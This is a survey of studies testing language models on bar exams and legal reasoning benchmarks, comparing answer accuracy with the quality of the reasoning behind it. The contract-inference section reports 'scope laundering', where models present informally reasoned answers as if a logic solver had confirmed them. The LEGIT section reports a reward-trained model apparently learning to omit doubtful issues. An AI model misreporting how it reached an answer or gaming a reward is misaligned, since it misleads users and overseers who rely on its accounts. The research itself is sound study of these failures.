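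The last row then takes only a little arithmetic. By his estimates, 31 percent of first-time candidates score below the usual pass mark of 270, and 62 percent score below GPT-4's 298. Among those who pass, the share that GPT-4 beats is

$$\frac{0.62 - 0.31}{1 - 0.31} \approx 0.45$$

Martínez's abstract instead gives the 48th percentile, which his own table lists for a score of 300. His estimate for the written parts, the 15th percentile, is less secure. He assumed that everyone who scored below 135 on them failed the exam, although some of these people pass because of a strong MBE score. He concedes that this assumption is implausible, and it probably makes the estimate somewhat too low.

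He then questioned the 140 itself. Official graders are specially trained, follow a detailed guide for each question, and first mark the same 30 anonymous essays to make sure they apply the same scale. Katz and colleagues were lawyers but reported no such training and no rubric. They compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" that Maryland publishes, but only the state's board knows what scores those answers received. When they first graded, they also knew which answers GPT-4 had written, although independent lawyers who later graded samples blind gave scores at least as high.

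Martínez calculates that if GPT-4's true score on the written parts were 9 points lower, it would fall to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates on those parts, and below the 5th percentile of those who passed. He agrees that GPT-4 almost certainly passed the exam as a whole, because the graders would have had to overscore it by 28 points for it to fail.

In the replication, GPT-4 scored 75.6 percent on the MBE, against 75.7 percent in the original study. Asking it to justify its answers made no significant difference, but other changes to the prompt mattered more. GPT-4 scored 70.9 percent when the prompt simply told it to answer the question, and 79.5 percent when the prompt included detailed instructions and worked examples. Those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time candidates.

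The gap between the multiple-choice and written results fits what law professors found in the same period. According to a summary in *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026), ChatGPT averaged about a C+ in blind grading at the University of Minnesota Law School. It stated many rules accurately but often missed key issues or applied the law too thinly. Martínez also cites a paper by Blair-Stanek and colleagues, in which GPT-4's law school grades ranged from C- in criminal law to B in tax. In both cases, graders could see the reasoning, and the results were less impressive than one would expect from a score of 75.7 percent on the MBE.

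### Multiple-choice results in 2025 and 2026

Recent MBE scores for large general-purpose models come from Descrybe, a legal technology company that sells a competing system. When it launched that system in March 2026, it published a comparison in a press release, *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026). Descrybe gave 200 MBE questions to ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, without web access. Each missed between 13 and 23, for scores of 88.5 to 93.5 percent. Descrybe reports that its own system answered all 200 correctly.

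The questions came from a practice exam that anyone can buy, so a perfect score might reflect earlier exposure to the answers as well as legal skill. The same applies to the three general models. Descrybe has explained its method and invited others to repeat the test. Outsiders could easily check which letters the models chose, but marks for reasoning depend more on the company's graders.

The three general models gave a total of 52 wrong answers, and by Descrybe's count 49 of these came with assertive, well-organised reasoning and no sign of doubt. Most of them used the wrong legal standard or misapplied the right one. In IRAC terms, these are failures of rule recall and rule application. A reader who judged the explanations only by their tone would miss nearly all of the errors.

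The three models' errors overlap more than they would by chance. Two or more models missed 11 questions. If the models had made errors independently at the same rates, this would have happened on only about 4, so some questions are probably hard for all of them. Descrybe describes the errors as largely non-overlapping because all three models missed only one of the 40 questions that at least one model missed. But because the errors are not independent, a feedback pipeline that adds a second model as a check would catch fewer errors than it would if they were.

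In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, independent researchers Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025) trained smaller models, the versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on up to 1,514 practice questions. Llama 3 averaged 36 percent before training and about 52 percent after training on 20 questions per subject, still well below the human average. Some of the improvement was unrelated to law, because before training about 30 percent of Llama 3's responses were in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. The untrained models also chose some letters more often than those letters appeared in the answer key. The same bias would distort a feedback model's labels, because a feedback model chooses between responses marked (A) and (B).

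Fernandes and colleagues scored only the chosen letter, as the real MBE does, and ignored the explanation. They also made a second version of their training material in which every explanation followed IRAC, and conclude that it helped Llama 3. The evidence for this is thin, because the two versions reached a similar range of scores, although accuracy rose more steadily with the number of examples in the IRAC version.

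In India, multiple-choice exams decide who enters law school and who can become a judge. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 6,218 official questions from four such exams and compared each model's marks with the average of the top human scorers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat that average on all four exams, by between 7.6 and 25.3 marks. GPT-5 Chat beat or matched it on three. The exams deduct a quarter of a mark for each wrong answer, but this hardly discourages guessing, because a blind guess among four options still earns 0.06 marks on average and a guess between two earns 0.375.

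### Essays that experts marked

Juvekar and colleagues also tested written answers, using the Advocate-on-Record exam that lawyers must pass to file in India's Supreme Court. The exam has four descriptive papers. Three models answered three of the 2023 papers, which covered procedure, professional ethics and leading cases. Five lawyers who hold the qualification marked each model's answers alongside those of that year's top scorer, without being told who wrote which.

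All five markers gave the human the higher total. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest, averaging 203 out of 300 against the human's 228. It matched the human on ethics (72.0 and 72.4) but fell 13 points behind on procedure and 12 on leading cases. Juvekar and colleagues call the leading-cases result a statistical tie, yet four of the five markers put the human 12 to 18 points ahead. The markers used the scale very differently, giving the same human procedure paper marks from 69 to 98.

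The markers complained that models left out controlling precedents and strayed from the question. They also noted that models recalled relevant cases without explaining why they mattered to the question, which is the same failure as restating that the Uniform Commercial Code covers goods and never saying that Alice's bike is one. Despite the blinding, the markers could probably often guess which scripts came from a model, because they noticed an "AI-sounding" style and some answers opened with phrases like "As an aspiring Advocate on Record". The researchers had also planned to include the fourth paper, on drafting legal documents, but in a pilot the examiner found Gemini's draft too far from the required format to mark.

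A model that loses to a top scorer could still pass the exam. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) uses an absolute scale instead. In Japan's written exam, candidates read a long narrative, find the legal issues and argue towards a conclusion. In one question, a produce dealer agrees to buy 5 kilograms of matsutake mushrooms for 500,000 yen, paying on delivery. Several more events follow, and the candidate must decide whether the seller can claim the price. One part of this question is 700 or 800 words long in English, about ten times the average in LegalBench's wordiest application task.

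GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus each answered 21 questions with three different prompts, producing 189 answers. The first prompt contained only the question, the second added sample answers, and the third also included the relevant statutes. Seven law faculty members marked the answers, one for each subject. The average score was 25.6 out of 100. On the real exam, a score below 25 is an outright fail. The markers graded 86 percent of the answers "poor" and none "excellent".

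The prompt with statutes is the closest match to a feedback model's job. Adding the statutes raised Claude 3 Opus's score from 30.4 to 37.1, but raised o3's and GPT-4o's by only about a point each. The markers' comments suggest why. Among the answers with comments, complaints about missing or wrong statutes fell from 34 to 17 percent once the prompt included the law, while complaints about weak application to the facts fell only from 31 to 28 percent. Supplying the law seems to have fixed much of the recall problem but little of the application problem.

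A law graduate then checked every statute and court decision that the models mentioned. About 15 percent of the references to statutes and 67 percent of the references to court decisions were false. Including the statutes in the prompt lowered the overall rate of false references for all three models.

The newest model tested dates from April 2025, so current models may do much better. Each subject had only one marker, so low marks in a subject could reflect either a strict marker or a hard subject. Choi and colleagues warn against comparing the models' marks with those of human candidates, because they couldn't reproduce the official marking.

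*LEXam*, which Fan, Ni and colleagues built in 2025 from 340 law exams, includes open-ended questions that require several connected steps of legal argument, so it tests more of IRAC than the MBE does. Long answers are expensive for experts to mark, so many such datasets rely on reference answers or automatic scoring, as Choi and colleagues note. Using a grader model instead is risky, because grader models have marked exam answers more generously than human examiners in both Poland (*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, 2025) and Thailand (*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, 2026).

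### When law professors prefer the model's answer

A more recent study at first seems to contradict the essay results. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, a working paper dated May 2026, Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues asked 16 US professors of contract law to write 40 questions of the kind students ask after class. The professors wrote their own answers, then compared pairs of answers without knowing whether a professor or a model had written them. Over 2,918 comparisons, they preferred the model's answer to a colleague's 75 percent of the time. The models did about as well as the best professor in the group.

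Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* reports that the researchers matched the model answers to the human ones in length and structure, so professors weren't simply choosing the longer answer. Nyarko says many questions required applying complex material to new situations. The preferences were also consistent across professors, which is evidence of a shared professional standard.

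The Indian and Stanford studies can both be right, because Nyarko and colleagues tested short explanations for students, while the Indian exam tested long answers on court procedure. The Indian study also compared models with the year's top scorer, whereas the Stanford study mostly compared them with ordinary professors. As with GPT-4's percentile, the result depends heavily on the comparison group.

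An expert's preference for one of two answers doesn't establish that the preferred answer is correct, because both might contain the same mistake. A win rate also doesn't show whether an answer won on its legal analysis or its clarity. The professors did use a more absolute measure when they flagged answers that they thought would harm students' learning. They flagged 3.5 percent of the model answers and 12 percent of their colleagues'. But harming students' learning isn't the same as misapplying the rule, and an expert can overlook an error that is well written. Nyarko cautions that the study doesn't show how best to use AI tools to improve students' learning.

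A preference model trained on the professors' choices would likewise learn which answers won, but not why.

### What an exam score shows about applying rules

A high multiple-choice score is good evidence that a model usually reaches the right outcome under settled rules in many areas of law. A model wouldn't get 90 percent on 200 four-option questions by luck alone, but if it narrowed every question it couldn't solve to two options and guessed, a score of 90 percent would mean that it had solved only 80 percent. An examiner also can't tell from the score whether a model misremembered a rule but still chose the right answer, as the second candidate did with the rule about the painter. To detect that, the examiner would have to change the facts until the wrong rule gave a different answer, or read the explanation.

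A feedback model that compares two responses can be right by accident more easily than a model taking the MBE, because it chooses between two options instead of four and a guess is right half the time. Its options also don't come with reasons attached, and the principle it applies is often a standard, whereas the MBE has an answer key. A strong bar exam score therefore makes it less likely that a feedback model will fail for lack of general legal knowledge or reading ability. It is much weaker evidence that the model will correctly apply "do not give misleading advice" to the laptop answer that leaves out the 15 percent deduction.

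Expert-marked essays come closer to testing how well a model applies rules to facts, because the marker can see whether it connected the two. But these essays usually receive a single overall mark, and a model can earn part of it with good organisation or a correct conclusion. Marking each part of the reasoning separately, as researchers have done with German case solutions, can distinguish rule application from these other strengths.

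## Studies that grade the reasoning as well as the answer

Guha and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-3.5 had to decide whether a federal court has diversity jurisdiction when a citizen of one US state sues a citizen of another for $34,000. The model correctly answered no, but its reason was that the parties were not diverse because they came from different states. Coming from different states is what makes parties diverse. The court lacks jurisdiction because the claim does not exceed $75,000.

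This reasoning would still have produced a no if the plaintiff had sued for $100,000, and that answer would have been wrong because the court would have had jurisdiction.

### Two marks for the same answer

In this invented example, a model answers 100 questions, and a grader marks both the outcome and the reasoning of each response:

| | Sound reasoning | Flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 64 | 16 |
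| Wrong answer | 5 | 15 |

The model's accuracy is 80 percent. The share of its right answers that come with flawed reasoning is

$$\frac{16}{64 + 16} = 0.20$$

A second model could also give 80 correct answers, but with flawed reasoning in only 2 of them, a share of 2.5 percent. The two models would have the same accuracy.

Separate averages for answers and reasoning don't show how often right answers have flawed explanations either. If a benchmark reports only that 80 of 100 answers were right and 69 of the explanations were sound, at least 11 right answers must have had flawed explanations. As many as 31 could have, if every flawed explanation accompanied a right answer. The share of right answers with flawed explanations is therefore somewhere between 14 and 39 percent.

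A model can apply a rule properly to each fact and then state the opposite outcome. The bottom-left cell covers this combination, which LegalBench's marking scheme doesn't allow.

The share also depends on what a grader counts as flawed. GPT-3.5's explanation of the $34,000 claim contained a false statement about the rule. Another explanation might contain nothing false but skip a condition or fail to cite a statute. Lawyers mark down both, but an omission is weaker evidence that the model misapplied the rule, since it may have applied the missing condition without mentioning it.

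### Issue trees from Korean judgments

Early work compared models with lawyers' own analyses. In *Can ChatGPT Perform Reasoning Using the IRAC Method in Analyzing Legal Scenarios*, Kang, Qu and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT legal scenarios that each involved about seven lines of reasoning. Without help from lawyers' analyses, ChatGPT averaged an F1 score of 0.49 out of 1 on the legal questions. Adding example scenarios with a lawyer's IRAC analysis helped only when the examples were similar to the new case. That result is now out of date, but Kang and colleagues also pointed out a lasting difficulty, which is that new evidence can overturn a legal conclusion that followed from the earlier facts.

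Having lawyers write out every line of reasoning is slow, so Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, used reasoning that courts had already written down. Their dataset, LEGIT, contains 24,406 civil and administrative judgments from Korean district courts. They left out cases in which the judge has discretion over the result, such as those about compensation for pain and suffering. A language model extracted the facts from each judgment and arranged the disputed issues in a tree, and the researchers corrected its output by hand for the 300 test cases.

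In one case, the beneficiary of an insurance policy sues the insurer for payment after a death. The claim and the court's final order, which dismissed it, are at the top of the tree. Below them is the question of whether the policy covers the death, which requires a sudden, fortuitous and external accident. Each of these three conditions is a separate issue. Whether the accident was external depends on whether the person died from choking or from an existing medical condition.

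Lee and colleagues use this case to illustrate two kinds of error. OpenAI's o3 made a *deduction error*, in which a model identifies the issue but reasons wrongly about the facts. It concluded from a paramedic's report that the person had choked to death, although other facts pointed to the medical condition. EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, a small model from LG, made a *decomposition error* by never listing the three conditions, which Lee and colleagues attribute to a lack of legal knowledge. In IRAC terms, o3 failed at rule application, and EXAONE failed at rule recall or issue spotting.

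Each response can earn up to 10 points, 5 of them for a correct final order. If the tree has $N$ issues below the top, a response earns $2/N$ points for each issue it mentions (*coverage*) and another $3/N$ for each issue it also decides as the court did (*correctness*).

Suppose a case has four issues. One response reaches the right order but mentions only two issues and decides one of them correctly, so it scores 5 + 1 + 0.75 = 6.75 points. Another reaches the wrong order but mentions all four issues and decides three correctly, so it scores 0 + 2 + 2.25 = 4.25 points. The order counts for so much of the total that the response with the worse reasoning scores higher. Learning anything about reasoning from LEGIT therefore requires looking at the separate parts of the score.

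GPT-4.1 had the highest total score of the 12 models, 5.71. The grader model that produced these scores was more lenient than the lawyers who checked a sample, so the true scores may be somewhat lower. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Lee and colleagues found a strong correlation between a response's marks for reasoning and whether it reached the right final order. Similarly, within the trees, a model was less likely to decide an issue correctly when it missed all the sub-issues beneath it or decided one of them wrongly. Wrongly decided sub-issues reduced accuracy more than missing ones.

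They suggest that better reasoning causes better final orders, but difficulty could explain at least part of the correlation, since final orders, coverage and correctness all got worse as the number of issues in a case increased. A hard case might lead a model to reason badly and also to guess the wrong order, even if the bad reasoning didn't cause the wrong order. A direct test would be to give a model the correct decisions on the sub-issues and check whether its final orders improve.

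Even with a strong correlation, a model can reach the right conclusion with poor support. In another case, a company with several creditors used a set-off agreement to pay off just one. Korean law lets the other creditors ask a court to cancel such a deal as a fraudulent conveyance if it meets three conditions. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 32-billion-parameter version of EXAONE 3.5 both correctly concluded that the deal was a fraudulent conveyance, but Gemini identified all three conditions while EXAONE mentioned only one. A grader who marked only their conclusions on this issue would have scored them equally. Both then got the final order wrong by making the favoured creditor pay the plaintiff directly.

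In one of two attempts to improve the scores, Lee and colleagues added to the prompt the statutes and precedents that the court had cited. This raised the totals of three models by 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 10, but most of the errors remained even when the model had the right law, as in the Japanese bar exam study.

Lee and colleagues also trained a small model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, using its LEGIT scores as the reward. The trained model reached more correct orders and decided more issues correctly, but it mentioned fewer issues. Lee and colleagues think it learned to leave out doubtful ones. Mentioning an issue never loses points directly, because a wrongly decided issue still earns its $2/N$ for coverage. If they are right, mentioning a doubtful issue must lower the score indirectly, when a mistake on it spreads upwards and makes the final order wrong.

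### Counting mismatches in German case solutions

German law students learn to solve cases in four written steps. They name the legal rule they will examine, define its elements, match the facts to each element, and state the result. German lawyers call the third step, rule application, *Subsumtion*. Markers grade the whole written solution, so a student who states the correct result but skips this step loses marks.

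*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) used this format to test 12 models on 596 exam cases and 531 short questions that required a yes-or-no answer and an explanation. A grader model, GPT-5.4-mini, compared each response with an expert's solution and gave separate marks for the result and for rule application, among other qualities. On the 581 exam cases from a law journal, the three strongest models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7) averaged 59 to 62 points out of 100, with 50 needed to pass.

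Because the grader marked the result and the reasoning of the same response, Nagl and colleagues could count the mismatches directly:

| | Journal exam cases (6,959 responses) | Short questions (6,365 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Right outcome, weak rule application | 18 | 175 |
| Wrong outcome, sound rule application | 16 | 222 |

On the short questions, the models answered yes or no correctly 4,824 times and incorrectly 1,541 times. Of the correct answers, 175, or about 3.6 percent, had weak rule application. The published rates for each group of models imply shares of about 1.2 percent for the strongest commercial models, 2.9 percent for the cheaper commercial ones, and 5.7 percent for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

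These figures are much lower than the gaps in LegalBench's 2023 scores would suggest. Newer models probably reason better, but the marking may also have missed some mismatches. The same grader model marked the result and the reasoning together, with access to the expert's solution, so a right result could have led it to mark the reasoning more leniently. Blind human markers might have done the same.

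The exam figure of 18 also depends heavily on the cutoff for "weak". Nagl and colleagues separately flagged 992 of the journal exam responses as long but shallow, meaning they exceeded 2,000 words but earned at most half the available marks for rule application and for depth on the main problems. Either nearly all of these responses also had poor results, or the cutoff for "weak" is well below half marks. If the cutoff is that low, the 18 leaves out many responses that reached a right result with mediocre reasoning.

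The strongest models and the open-weight models also tended to make different types of error. Long but shallow responses made up 20 percent of the strongest models' exam solutions and 13.5 percent of the open-weight models'. Open-weight models more often wrote well-organised solutions based on the wrong legal rules, in 11 percent of their responses compared with 3 percent for the strongest models. The strongest models seem to have mostly learned to find the right law, but they still have difficulty applying it thoroughly to the facts.

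Rule application was sound in 222 of the wrong answers to short questions, or about one in seven. Nagl and colleagues describe both these answers and the 175 right answers with weak rule application as inconsistent, meaning that the model's stated answer doesn't follow from its own reasoning. In the 222 cases, a reader who relied only on the yes or no would be misled, but one who followed the explanation to its end would usually get the right answer.

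### Chinese cases marked item by item

For *PLAWBENCH*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked with 39 Chinese legal experts, who wrote separate marking criteria for every question. The largest part of the benchmark has 750 practical cases, and a grader model scores each response on its conclusion, its facts, the reasoning that connects the facts to the law, and the statutes cited. The table gives the percentage of available marks that five of the 24 models earned.

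| Model | Conclusion | Facts | Reasoning | Statutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 72.0 | 77.8 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.9 | 88.3 | 60.4 | 48.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.8 | 83.6 | 65.5 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-Max | 67.5 | 91.0 | 62.8 | 45.1 |
| GPT-4o | 54.8 | 67.9 | 34.5 | 15.8 |

All 24 models scored lower on reasoning than on conclusions. The gap ranged from 3.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 20.3 for GPT-4o, the oldest model in the table. A model that scores well on conclusions and badly on reasoning probably reaches some correct conclusions through poor reasoning, but the gap doesn't measure how many. The marking is also stricter for reasoning, because a response earns credit for it only if the steps are in a correct logical order.

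That strictness matters most for cases that need a chain of intermediate answers. Every model did worse on these than on cases where the grader could simply match key points, and some of the strongest models' reasoning scores fell by more than 6 percent. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, but Shi and colleagues think it was already too low to fall much further.

One example shows how a correct conclusion can make a response look better than it is. A couple divorced on paper so that they could qualify to buy a home and keep their public rental housing. They went on living together, and later disagreed about how to divide lottery winnings. The model's response correctly concluded that each of them owned half. A grader model gave the response 76.5 out of 80 without the list of criteria and 49 with it.

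The response lost 15 of those 31 marks for missing statutes, 10 for missing facts, and only 6 for its analysis. For instance, it never mentioned why the couple had divorced, and it treated a disputed receipt only as possible fraud, without asking whether one side had signed it under a serious misunderstanding. It still earned all 10 marks for its conclusion and 24 of the 30 for analysis. Its faults were therefore mostly omissions, although Shi and colleagues present it as an example of flawed reasoning. GPT-3.5's explanation of the $34,000 claim, by contrast, stated the rule backwards.

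### Answers that only appear to come from a proof

In all of these studies, the standard for good reasoning is a court's judgment or an expert's solution. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) also uses a *solver*, a computer program that works out whether statements written as logical formulas can all be true together. If a model claims to have derived its answer from the formulas, researchers can run the solver on them and see whether it gives the same result.

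The questions came from real non-disclosure agreements. Each one pairs a passage from a contract with a statement, and the model has to choose between three labels. *Entailment* means that the passage guarantees the statement, *contradiction* means that the passage rules it out, and everything else is *neutral*. With $P$ for the passage and $H$ for the statement, the strict tests are

$$\text{entailment: } P \land \neg H \text{ is impossible} \qquad \text{contradiction: } P \land H \text{ is impossible}$$

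The symbol $\land$ means "and", and $\neg$ means "not".

Lawyers often read contracts less strictly than this. In one example, the passage requires the recipient to use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The statement to be labelled is that the recipient may not use it for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. Under the strict test the label is neutral, because the passage does not say that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, though many readers would say that the statement follows. Wang and colleagues relabelled part of an existing dataset using the strict test, and 89 of the 109 labels they changed went from entailment or contradiction to neutral.

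They then tested five models with four methods. The plain prompt contained the instructions that human annotators had followed. The structured prompt took the model through more steps but still asked for a direct answer. In the third method, the model translated the contract and the statement into formulas and reported a classification as if it had run the solver. In the fourth, the researchers ran the solver on the formulas. The table gives each method's accuracy in percent. Always answering "neutral" would have scored 48.

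| Model | Plain prompt | Structured prompt | Model reports the solver's answer | Solver runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 53.2 | 83.0 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 62.2 | 64.2 | 45.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 58.8 | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 61.5 | 69.1 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 42.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that formal structure improves accuracy. The third method beat the structured prompt for all five models but beat the plain prompt for only three. Compared with the plain prompt, Claude's accuracy rose by almost 20 points, far more than any other model's, while DeepSeek's fell by about 4 points.

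The models' answers in the third method often didn't match the formulas they had written. The model would report entailment or contradiction, but when the researchers ran the solver, the result was neutral. Wang and colleagues call this *scope laundering*. The model reasons informally, fills a gap in the contract with its own assumption, and presents the answer as if it had come from a proof. In the example about the purpose of disclosure, a model would do this if it wrote formulas that left out the link between the two purposes and then reported that the solver had confirmed entailment.

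All five models did this, at rates from 15.3 percent for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5 percent for Qwen. Qwen's rate was 28.6 percent after excluding formulas that the solver couldn't use. The opposite failure, in which the solver correctly found an entailment or contradiction that the model missed, was much rarer, at 0.7 to 4.4 percent.

Accuracy could improve without faithful inference partly because translating a contract into formulas made the models more cautious. Claude wrongly labelled neutral cases as entailments in 28.9 percent of all examples with the structured prompt, but in only 8.9 percent with the third method. Since neutral was the most common label, a model could gain accuracy by becoming more reluctant to find an entailment, whether or not it followed the logic. This reluctance can go too far, as it did with DeepSeek, which made the same error in only 2.9 percent of examples but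 labelled another 26.2 percent neutral when they were entailments.

The solver's answer was also often wrong, because a solver can work only with the formulas it receives. If the model omits a condition in the contract from its formulas, the solver returns "neutral", and the model's informal answer may well be right. This probably explains some of Claude's 8.5-point advantage over the solver. When the informal answer is right, it belongs in the top-right cell of the two-by-two table, because the label is correct but the account of how the model reached it is false. The laundering rates include mismatches in which the model's label was wrong, so they don't measure the share of right answers with flawed reasoning.

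Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about the labels. Two annotators agreed on 81 percent of them, with a kappa of 0.63, and disagreed mostly over whether a case was neutral or an entailment. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest using the solver to show lawyers the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the result, so that they can decide whether to accept those assumptions.

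### Whether an explanation shows how the model reached its answer

Apart from the solver's result, all this evidence comes from text that a model wrote, which may not describe how the model produced its answer. Wang and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) to support the view that written reasoning often reflects rough shortcuts, not logical inference. Scope laundering is an unusually clear example because the solver provides an independent check on the model's written account of what it did.

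The objection applies to both bad and good explanations. GPT-3.5 may have applied the diversity rule backwards and got the right answer by luck, because the amount was too small. Or it may have answered no because $34,000 was below the limit, then written a bad explanation. A model that gives a perfect explanation may have recognised a familiar type of question and added the legal argument afterwards.

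Grading explanations is still useful for lawyers. A court's written reasons may not show how the judge first came to a view of the case either, but other lawyers can check whether those reasons support the outcome. A client who relies on a model's advice needs reasons that will hold up, so a false statement of the rule is a serious fault even if the model didn't use that rule to reach its answer. The objection doesn't weaken BenGER, PLawBench and LEGIT as tests of how well a model can justify an answer.

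It does weaken them as evidence about how a model will decide the next case, which is what matters most for a feedback model, whose labels don't include an explanation. Some of the findings suggest that written reasoning does influence the answer. Nagl and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen3-235B, and the one that reasons at length before answering scored 4.1 points higher on the short legal questions and 3.5 points higher on a small set of new exam cases. These gains are modest, and some of the difference may come from the two versions' different training. The 222 responses that applied the rules soundly but gave a wrong answer show that a model can also write good reasoning and then not follow it.

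A second question could show which account of GPT-3.5's answer is right, which further grading of the same explanation can't do. If the model used the backwards rule, it should also deny jurisdiction when the plaintiff sues for $100,000. If it based its answer on the amount and merely gave a bad explanation, it should change its answer to yes. A model can also change its answer by chance, so a researcher would need to repeat both questions and use many pairs of cases that differ in a single fact.

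## Controlled tests with exceptions, multi-part rules and long rule sets

A model that correctly answers a question about diversity jurisdiction may have applied the rule, or it may have seen a similar question in its training data. Researchers can remove the second possibility by inventing a statute for the test, since the model can't have memorised it and has to work from the text in the prompt. A feedback model given a newly written principle also has to work from the text in its prompt.

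Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme used this method in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023). They first asked GPT-3 about real US tax law and found that it remembered the statutes imperfectly, which makes it hard to tell whether a wrong answer comes from misreading the law or misremembering it. They then wrote simple artificial statutes, and GPT-3 did badly even on straightforward questions about them. GPT-3 is several generations old and its scores are out of date, but researchers still use the method.

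Invented rules have two other advantages. A researcher can change one feature, such as the number of exceptions, and keep everything else the same. A short program can also work out the right answer, so nobody has to grade the model's answers by hand. But real law is vaguer. A rule whose answer a program can compute is precise, like "65 miles per hour", and success on it is little evidence that a model can apply a standard like "no faster than is reasonable".

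### An exception to an exception

Suppose a shop has this rule: "A customer must show a receipt to get a refund, unless she bought the item through a store account, unless the item was on clearance." The second "unless" cancels the first, so an account holder who wants to return a clearance item needs a receipt after all. With $A$ for having a receipt, $B$ for buying through an account, $C$ for a clearance item, and $\lor$ for "or", the customer gets a refund when

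$$A \lor (B \land \neg C)$$

Ann has no receipt but bought an ordinary kettle through her account. She doesn't meet the receipt requirement, but the account exception covers her and nothing cancels it, so she gets a refund. Ben's case is the same except that his kettle was on clearance. That cancels his exception, so the receipt requirement applies again and he gets no refund. Cara bought a clearance kettle through her account and kept the receipt. The clearance condition cancels her exception too, but she gets a refund because she meets the receipt requirement.

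A reader can go wrong in at least three ways.

| Customer | Correct answer | Reader ignores both exceptions | Reader stops at the first exception | Reader thinks clearance items are never refundable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: no receipt, account, ordinary item | Refund | No refund | Refund | Refund |
| Ben: no receipt, account, clearance item | No refund | No refund | Refund | No refund |
| Cara: receipt, account, clearance item | Refund | Refund | Refund | No refund |

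The three conditions can combine in eight ways. The reader who ignores both exceptions is wrong only about customers like Ann, so he gets seven of the eight right. The reader who stops at the first exception also gets seven right, and the one who thinks clearance items are never refundable gets six. On a test that drew its cases evenly from the eight combinations, someone who read only the first clause would score 87.5 percent. A test needs many cases like Ann's, Ben's and Cara's to detect these errors.

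### The spacecraft statute

*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tests language models largely on cases like these. All three authors are affiliated with Aethis, whose product is a rule engine, a program that applies rules written as logical formulas. They therefore have a commercial interest in showing that language models apply rules unreliably, though they have published their test questions, software and results.

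The test has 225 scenarios under four sets of rules. Two sets come from real British naturalisation requirements, one is an invented statute on certifying spacecraft crews, and one is an invented insurance policy modelled on real clauses for construction projects. Each model received the full text of the rules and a list of facts about the applicant or claim, and returned "eligible" or "not eligible" with a reason. The researchers ran each scenario three times and took the majority answer.

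The strongest models made no mistakes on the two British sets, which have several alternative routes to eligibility but no exceptions nested inside each other. The spacecraft statute has nested exceptions. An applicant needs 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence, but people aged 60 or over are exempt unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt regardless of age or mission.

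In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right. In the other seven, it rejected an eligible applicant. One of these applicants was a 59-year-old with 1,000 flight hours and no licence, who was too young for the age exemption but had enough hours for the veteran exemption. Simpson and colleagues think most of the models treated the veteran exemption as if it depended on age.

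Claude also rejected a 60-year-old with a licence and 999 hours who applied for an orbital mission. The applicant meets the basic requirement, so it doesn't matter that orbital missions cancel the age exemption. Refusing Cara her refund would be the same mistake, although the wrong answer alone doesn't prove that Claude reasoned this way.

The researchers then ran each of the seven failed scenarios ten more times, and Claude got all 70 answers wrong. They calculated that its chance of success on any one attempt was at most about 4 percent. The calculation treats the attempts as independent, but the researchers used a low-randomness setting, so repeated runs would have tended to resemble each other anyway. Another table shows one correct answer in three attempts on a veteran case, so the failures may not have been uniform. They were still systematic enough that taking a majority vote over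 many runs would not have fixed them. A feedback model with such an error would mislabel the same kind of case each time.

Simpson and colleagues also tried to correct the error with a new prompt that told the model to evaluate each exemption independently and warned it about chains of exceptions. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but Claude now approved 20 ineligible applicants, up from none. It accepted people with 499 flight hours, people with expired medical certificates, and people over 60 on orbital missions. Its accuracy fell from 89.7 to 64.7 percent.

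GPT-5.4 had answered all 68 scenarios correctly with the original prompt and got one wrong with the new one. The researchers tested only this correction, and by July 2026 they hadn't run the three others they had planned, so a better prompt might still work. Editing a written principle to fix a mistake could cause the same problem. If a feedback model is too strict about one exception, adding a sentence that tells it to take exceptions seriously could make it too lenient elsewhere. Here, rechecking only the cases that prompted the edit would have shown errors falling from seven to four and missed the 20 new ones.

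### Accuracy that changes under the same model name

In April 2026, Simpson and colleagues repeated the spacecraft test with the same prompt, the same software and the same model name. Claude Opus 4.6 now got 67 of the 68 scenarios right. Anthropic had not announced a new version. Other scores moved too:

| Model and test | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, spacecraft | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
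| Claude Sonnet 4.6, spacecraft | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| GPT-5.4, construction insurance | 56 of 58 | 74 of 74, including 16 new scenarios |

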